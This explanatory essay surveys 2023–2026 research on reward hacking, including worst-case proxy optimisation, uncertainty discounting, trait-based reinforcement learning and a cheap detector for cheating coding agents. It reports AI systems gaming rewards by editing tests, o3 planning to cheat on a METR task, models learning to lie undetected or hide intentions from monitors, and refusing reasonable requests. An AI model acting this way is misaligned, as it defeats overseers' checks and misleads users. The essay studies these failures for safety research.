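*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a policy that already behaves tolerably. It assumes that in the situations this policy reaches, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, and the method trains the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

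If the proxy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, the worst-case improvement is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is how much the new policy raises the proxy. D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how much the situations and actions have changed from those of the starting policy. The formula penalises changes in behaviour that the gain in the proxy doesn't account for. With r = 0.6, a policy that raises the proxy by 2 with a D of 5 has a worst case of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so it is an improvement under every reward in the set. If D is 13, the worst case is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2, so the same gain in the proxy could come with a loss in the true reward.

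Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including the traffic, pandemic and blood sugar simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. They compared it with the earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which also penalises changes in the situations a system reaches. The new method did far better in the worst case. In the pandemic simulation, for example, it scored about −63, compared with −292,000 for the earlier method at a matching setting. But the new method maximises this worst-case score, so we would expect it to have a large advantage.

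The results on the true reward, which neither method could see during training, are closer. Higher numbers are better:

| Environment | Starting policy | Earlier method | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

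Worst-case training improved on the starting policy in all five environments, while the earlier method made the pandemic policy worse. But the earlier method achieved a higher true reward in three of the five. The comparison somewhat favours the earlier method, because its developers chose its settings using the true reward, which developers couldn't do in practice.

The weak point is r, which nobody knows without access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic simulation, and only 0.3 and 0.4 led to a better true reward than the starting policy. At 0.9, the true reward was −1,337, compared with the starting policy's −1,004. They selected 0.3 without using the true reward, which is encouraging, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They suggest estimating it from a sample of cases where someone has measured the true reward. The guarantee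 doesn't cover situations that the starting policy never reaches, so it wouldn't protect Alice's robot from the lava.

#### Trusting uncertain rewards less

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the estimated value of an action when the estimates disagree:

score = average estimate / (1 + λ(α × model disagreement + β × rater disagreement))

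The system measures model disagreement across its five internal value estimates and rater disagreement across three simulated raters. A higher λ penalises disagreement more heavily. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action with an average value of 4 falls to 0.36 if the disagreements are 1 and 3. An action with an average value of 2 falls only to 1.33 if both disagreements are 0.1, so the system chooses the second action despite its lower average.

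In the main test, the system moved around a grid of 100 squares containing traps, which offered a tempting reward but were bad according to the true reward. It visited the traps 274 times in the last 100 attempts, 93.6 percent less often than a standard method, which visited them about 4,290 times. In a smaller grid, measuring the disagreement without acting on it reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5 per attempt. Visits fell to nearly zero once the system used the disagreement to discount rewards.

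This is weak evidence, partly because one simulated rater was designed to score the traps erratically, which made disagreement a reliable sign of a trap. The average true return on the smaller grid was also still negative, at −4.0, though much better than the standard method's −19.8. The paper's figures also conflict. Another table reports 10 trap visits on the 100-square grid instead of 274, and the paper gives the gap between observed and true returns as 3.2, although the returns it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

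Even with better evidence, the method would detect only errors that the estimates don't share. If all the raters see the same tidy screen, they will agree, and so will reward models trained on their choices. The method would then treat the reward as fully reliable. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, combining several reward models improved the true score only from 15.97 to 16.12.

#### How close are these tests to real systems?

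Even the test with a language model is far from a deployed chatbot. Its proxy was a model with 70 million parameters, and its "true" reward was the score of a model with 8 billion, not anyone's considered judgement. The other environments are simulations with a true reward that the researchers wrote down in advance. Researchers need such a reward to measure whether a method works, but the developers of a chatbot don't have one, which is the hardest part of the problem. These experiments make it plausible that using uncertainty can reduce reward hacking, but they give little evidence of how much it would help in a system that talks to millions of people or works unsupervised for days.

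### More comparisons of the same kind

Learning a reward from people improves on writing one by hand. Raters can reward tact, clarity or a comfortable ride without defining them, and developers can collect new comparisons when a system starts to behave in ways that earlier comparisons didn't cover. This works best when people can see the whole result and recognise whether it is good.

But the learned reward is still a proxy. It predicts what certain people would choose, given what they saw and how carefully they looked, and training can exploit any difference between those choices and what the people want. Developers therefore still need safeguards such as the KL penalty, and systems that influence their raters remain a concern.

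Collecting more data removes only some of the error. With 100 comparisons of the agent's screens, the estimated advantage of hiding errors was 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.33. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error would fall to about 0.03, but the estimate would still be 2.2. The developer would have a more precise measure of how much raters like a tidy screen but would learn nothing more about how many records the agent had converted.

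## Does it help that language models understand what people mean?

If you ask a current chatbot to shorten an email, it keeps details like the meeting time and the apology, even though a blank page would be shorter. If you ask how to get your mother out of a burning building, it assumes you want her alive. It has learned from a huge amount of human writing what people usually want when they make such requests.

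The strongest objection to the idea that rewards are hard to specify is that language models can understand what people mean. Designers can't list everything that matters, but perhaps they no longer need to, because a language model can fill in the rest. Telling a machine to "do what I mean" used to be useless, but it now mostly works for everyday requests.

### Was understanding ever the hard part?

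Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used this point against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares. He split the problem into two parts:

1. Specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. Make an AI system pursue the outcomes that this function ranks highly.

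Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both parts to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving part 1. He meant that GPT-4 could convey human values as well as understand them. A system that understood human values perfectly could still be useless as a judge if it lied or refused to answer. GPT-4 did answer, and its opinions about right and wrong were usually sensible. Barnett expected people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate stand-in for human values. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

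Yudkowsky replied in the post's comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. He thinks building a system that predicts what people want is straightforward in theory, but building one that wants the same things is much harder. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because complicated preferences are harder to instill in a system than simple ones.

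One commenter summarised Barnett's view as saying that a program no longer needs a long description of human values, since a single line of code can call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this summary. Another commenter answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model can be built into the system and follow the system's reasoning.

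That deals with speed and context, but a stranger and a language model can both misjudge plans. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is terrible but the judge rates it excellent. A system that compares three plans will rarely come across one of these, but a system that searches 10,000 will find about ten and rank them at or near the top. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He is probably right about a system that chooses between a few ordinary plans, but one that searches far more plans needs a judge that makes far fewer mistakes.

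### What MIRI had written

Barnett's quotations from older MIRI texts support his claim that MIRI considered specifying values hard. In 2016, Soares wrote that extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

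But the quotations also show that MIRI didn't think understanding would be enough. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI warned against relying on a system just because it was smart enough to work out the intended goals. People understand natural selection, for example, and still use contraception. MIRI concluded that designers would also have to build the system to pursue those goals.

Each side seems right about part of the record, though the quotations that show this were chosen by one side. MIRI's researchers seem to have been wrong about timing. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. His colleague Rob Bensinger later acknowledged that they hadn't expected language abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early. Because they did, people can now use a machine's understanding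 of language to design and check rewards long before any machine is powerful enough to take over. That is a good reason to be more optimistic, but not to consider the problem solved.

A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point. He wrote that around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly imagined a system that would follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually carry out instructions the way the user meant them. This version is harder to dismiss because it is about what the models do as well as what they know. But the models behave this way partly because developers trained them to, and some of that training used rewards.

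### From a document to a reward

Developers now describe the behaviour they want in long documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents are written in ordinary prose, so developers have to turn them into examples or scores before they can train a model on them.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reviews several methods. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Feedback from an AI model then reinforces the principles. *Deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers.

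A document can guide a model without covering every case. A 2023 study found that even the principle "do what's best for humanity" partly worked on problems that a handwritten list of bad traits had left out. Anthropic researchers reported in 2026 that a model did better in new situations after training on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour than after training on examples alone.

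When developers use such a document in reinforcement learning, another language model typically reads it and scores the answers, as a commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) points out. The reward therefore depends on the grader's interpretation of the document, and that interpretation is still a proxy for what the developers wanted when they wrote it.

On hard tasks, even an accurate grader can end up rewarding mostly bad answers. Suppose a grader passes every good answer and 5 percent of bad ones. If 10 percent of a model's answers are good, the grader passes 100 good answers and 45 bad ones out of every 1,000. On a harder task where only 1 percent are good, it passes 10 good answers and about 50 bad ones, so five out of six rewarded answers are bad. The damage is limited if the bad answers have nothing in common, but if the grader tends to pass bad answers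 with a particular feature, such as confident-sounding citations, training will make that feature more common.

A grader also can't penalise what it doesn't notice. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one. In practice they are the same, because the system only loses points when someone detects the lie. Anthropic or OpenAI can't change this by asking for honesty, however clearly they word the request.

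### Rewarding fifteen traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether rewarding good character in a limited set of situations would improve behaviour elsewhere. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, patience, willingness to accept correction, and care about what could go wrong. They also chose twelve domains, such as medicine, law, engineering, education and creative writing. A language model then wrote difficult conversations for each trait in different domains, along with criteria for a good answer.

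In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are in the middle of a job. The director hasn't asked for the robots to keep working, but obviously wants them to. The criteria favour the lowest-risk option that would work. Any update should be limited to a few robots that are charging, and the answer should include a plan for reversing it and a warning that some risk remains.

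These conversations made up 5 percent of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model. The improvement is unsurprising, since the training rewarded those traits.

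The more interesting results come from 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its mean gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The model did significantly worse on three tests, but the paper doesn't name them, so it is hard to say how much they matter.

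To check whether the conversations alone explained the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. This is good evidence that the reward caused the improvement.

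#### Only medical conversations

In the most informative experiment, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with a mean gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains were significant, and so was one decline. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though a list of rules for good medical advice wouldn't mention editing a program's tests.

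Leaving out health and science gave a similar result in the other direction, since that model still improved on health tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthens a general character. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and rewarding careful, honest medical advice may make it act more like a careful, honest person in general, which would be a welcome example of what dog breeders call a correlated response. The reverse happened when training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile.

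If this explanation is right, developers don't need a complete list of good behaviours, because a model that learns some of them will also learn some of the others. But the connection is weak. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11. That is higher than chance would produce, but a model that did well on one test often did poorly on another. The health-trained model, at 0.400, also still cheated a lot.

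#### How much the gains show

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On a set of alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of the time and the comparison model 13.2 percent. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 percent. A refusal can be the right answer to a harmful request, but a model that refuses a reasonable request hasn't understood its user any better.

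Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at questions that neither model refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. However, seven of the tests measured the trained traits, which leaves an average gain of about 0.06 on the other 13. On a test of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, the gain nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.549 and 0.551. So the model improved in ways other than refusing more, but the improvement was smaller than the headline figures suggest and varied widely between tests.

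OpenAI also ran the study on its own models, many of the tests are internal, and outsiders can't repeat the training. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the reward depended on how a grader applied a set of criteria. If the tests' graders have similar weaknesses to that grader, a model could improve its scores partly by learning what graders score highly. The clearest check on this is a group of 16 tests based on real users' conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, and although its mean gain was only 3.6 points, that is still encouraging for so small a change in the training data.

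### Following the wording and missing the point

Users of a coding agent don't write a reward function, but the agent still works from an incomplete description of what they want. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, call the result "reward hacking in userspace". The user's intention includes alternatives she has already rejected and constraints she takes for granted. She states only part of this in her request, and the agent may choose the plan that takes the least effort while still fitting her words.

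If a user asks an agent to make a program fast, the agent may write code that nobody can maintain. If the user asks for as much test coverage as possible, the agent may write tests that run every line of the program without checking whether any of it works. A thoughtful programmer would avoid both, even though the requests don't rule them out.

To detect this kind of behaviour, Belenky and colleagues took a public dataset of agents' attempts at command-line tasks and trained a small network on a laptop to recognise the attempts that had earned a reward by cheating. It ranked a random cheating attempt above a random honest one about 95 percent of the time. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts, it caught 83 percent of the cheating. In a direct comparison with GPT-5.4 on a smaller set of attempts, the network caught 91 percent of the cheating and GPT-5.4 caught 71 percent.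 They roughly estimated that the network cost about a ten-thousandth as much to run.

These numbers are less comforting if cheating is rare. Suppose one attempt in 100 involves cheating. In 10,000 attempts, the network would catch 83 of the 100 cheats but also flag 495 honest attempts, so about six in seven alarms would be false.

It also relied heavily on what the agents wrote about their work. Without that text, it caught 9 percent of the cheating, and a version trained only on the agents' actions and their results caught 23 percent. When the researchers had another model reword 30 attempts in neutral language, 7 escaped detection. An agent that described its cheating in innocent terms would therefore often get past it.

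None of this shows how often agents miss the point of a request, because the agents in the dataset were told to cheat. The cases described earlier are better evidence of unprompted behaviour, and they include two kinds of failure. ChatGPT misunderstood the user who lost his spreadsheet data, so understanding him better or asking him what he meant would have prevented the loss. But OpenAI's o3 planned to cheat on one of METR's tasks while recognising that the user didn't want this, so better understanding wouldn't have helped.

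Belenky and colleagues suggest asking what each request left out that made cheating the best way to satisfy its wording. The answers could help people write better instructions and tests, but they would help less with a model like o3, which mostly ignored instructions not to cheat.

### Training a system's aims too little or too much

Even a system that starts out wanting roughly what people mean may not stay that way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers future systems that keep learning from rewards, as people do. He separates their beliefs from their wants. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your beliefs, while enjoying a new hobby changes what you want. Rewards gradually shape the system's wants to match the reward function, including its mistakes.

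Suppose a system gives each kind of behaviour a value and usually does whatever has the highest value. Each time it tries something, it moves the value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Honesty has a value of 8 and earns a reward of 8. From human text, the system has learned a value of −5 for lying and 12 for flattery. The designers have limited the reward for flattery to 2, but they can't detect a certain kind of lie, which earns 10. The system occasionally tries each behaviour during training.

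| Tries of each behaviour before training stops | Flattery | Honesty | Undetected lying | What the system prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 8 | −0.9 | Flattery |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8 | 4.8 | Honesty |
| 30 | 2.4 | 8 | 9.4 | Undetected lying |

If the designers stop too early, the system keeps an unwanted aim that the reward would have corrected. If they continue too long, it learns to exploit the reward. In this example, stopping anywhere between 5 and 19 tries gives them an honest system, but real designers wouldn't know those numbers.

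There may also be no good time to stop the system's learning. Byrnes suspects that a system would learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learned to avoid misleading them, because people's annoyance gives it immediate feedback. He thinks it would be better to pause only some kinds of learning. Human compassion may work this way. People learn it in each other's company, but most don't unlearn it when their friends aren't there to see what they do and be hurt by it. Byrnes proposes that the brain updates this part of its values mainly when other people are present.

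#### Carrying an idea into a new world

A system that stops updating its aims has to apply its old ideas to new situations. Suppose developers find the concept of human flourishing inside a system and make it a very strong goal for the system. Byrnes worries about new technology creating situations in which parts of that concept conflict. A person would consult their own reactions to decide whether such a situation was good. The system would lack the human reactions behind the concept, so it might extend the concept in a way that people found appalling.

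Chatbots already give sensible opinions about science fiction, but Byrnes argues that those questions aren't really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He compares a truly new situation to today's world as an ancient Egyptian would see it.

One commenter disagrees, arguing that people get much of their morality from culture rather than instinct. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery, and later generations changed their minds partly through argument. A language model that has learned from the same arguments may be able to extend them too. This seems a reasonable hope for situations that resemble past moral disputes, but neither side can test it on situations that nobody has imagined.

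#### Research on the reward itself

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that researchers give too little thought to rewards. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change what a system learns. If a program gets −1 for winning a board game and +1 for losing, instead of the reverse, it will become an expert at losing.

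He wants researchers to study how the brain's own rewards produce kindness, and to consider rewards that depend on what a system is thinking as well as what it does. He believes such rewards are necessary for a safe system of the kind he has in mind, but not sufficient. A reward for curiosity also depends on what a system is thinking, but he expects it to make matters worse.

For language models, the nearest equivalent would be to reward what a model writes while it reasons. As METR has warned, this could teach the model to conceal its intentions. So Byrnes's proposal would need a way to read a system's thoughts that the system couldn't learn to fool, and nobody has one yet.

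Byrnes considers today's language models much easier to align than the systems he worries about. But a commenter on his post argues that these models need the same research, because most researchers working on their alignment study only the few rewards developers already use. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations the same and changed the reward, which is a small example of what this research could look like.

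### Does a model act on what it understands?

Developers could measure the gap between understanding and motivation more directly than they usually do by asking a model what the user would want, giving it the task separately, and comparing its answer with its behaviour. Suppose two agents each fail their users in 20 of 100 tasks. The first misjudged what the user wanted in 18 of its failures, and the second in only 2. An overall score would rate them equally, but clearer instructions would mainly help the first agent, while the second would need a different reward.

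A model would give stronger evidence of its motivation if it kept doing what people wanted when it could gain more by doing something else. Developers could offer it an easy way to cheat, make detection seem unlikely, and gradually increase the benefit of cheating. A model that behaves well only because it rarely gains from cheating should start to cheat as the benefit rises. The test works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test, which is becoming harder to ensure.

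In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik accepts that current language models care about people's preferences in some sense, but says the important question is whether powerful systems will do so robustly. They would have to generalise correctly (for instance, by not simply maximising approval), have no competing aims, and keep behaving well under much stronger optimisation. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters to block bad requests or answers.

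Other commenters disagree about whether it makes sense to say that a model predicts people's preferences without sharing them. One asks what observation could show this. Another, Max H, says he would certainly accept that a complete simulation of a human brain had preferences, but he doubts that current models do anything similar. That is a very demanding standard, and developers deciding whether to trust a model can learn more from Kovarik's, which they can partly test.

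Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the first, they instructed models to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by similar amounts when instructed to be a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

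In the second, they trained models to give bad medical advice and tested whether this made them worse in other ways. On a set of general alignment questions, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection, so the result is hard to interpret. Jagadeesh and colleagues also warn that making a model's character harder to change could lock in a bad one.

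The trait-trained model therefore resisted harmful instructions better, but it still lost about a quarter of its score when told to be a bad adviser. Its training also rewarded willingness to accept correction, yet afterward it scored only 0.468 out of 1 on new conversations that tested this trait.
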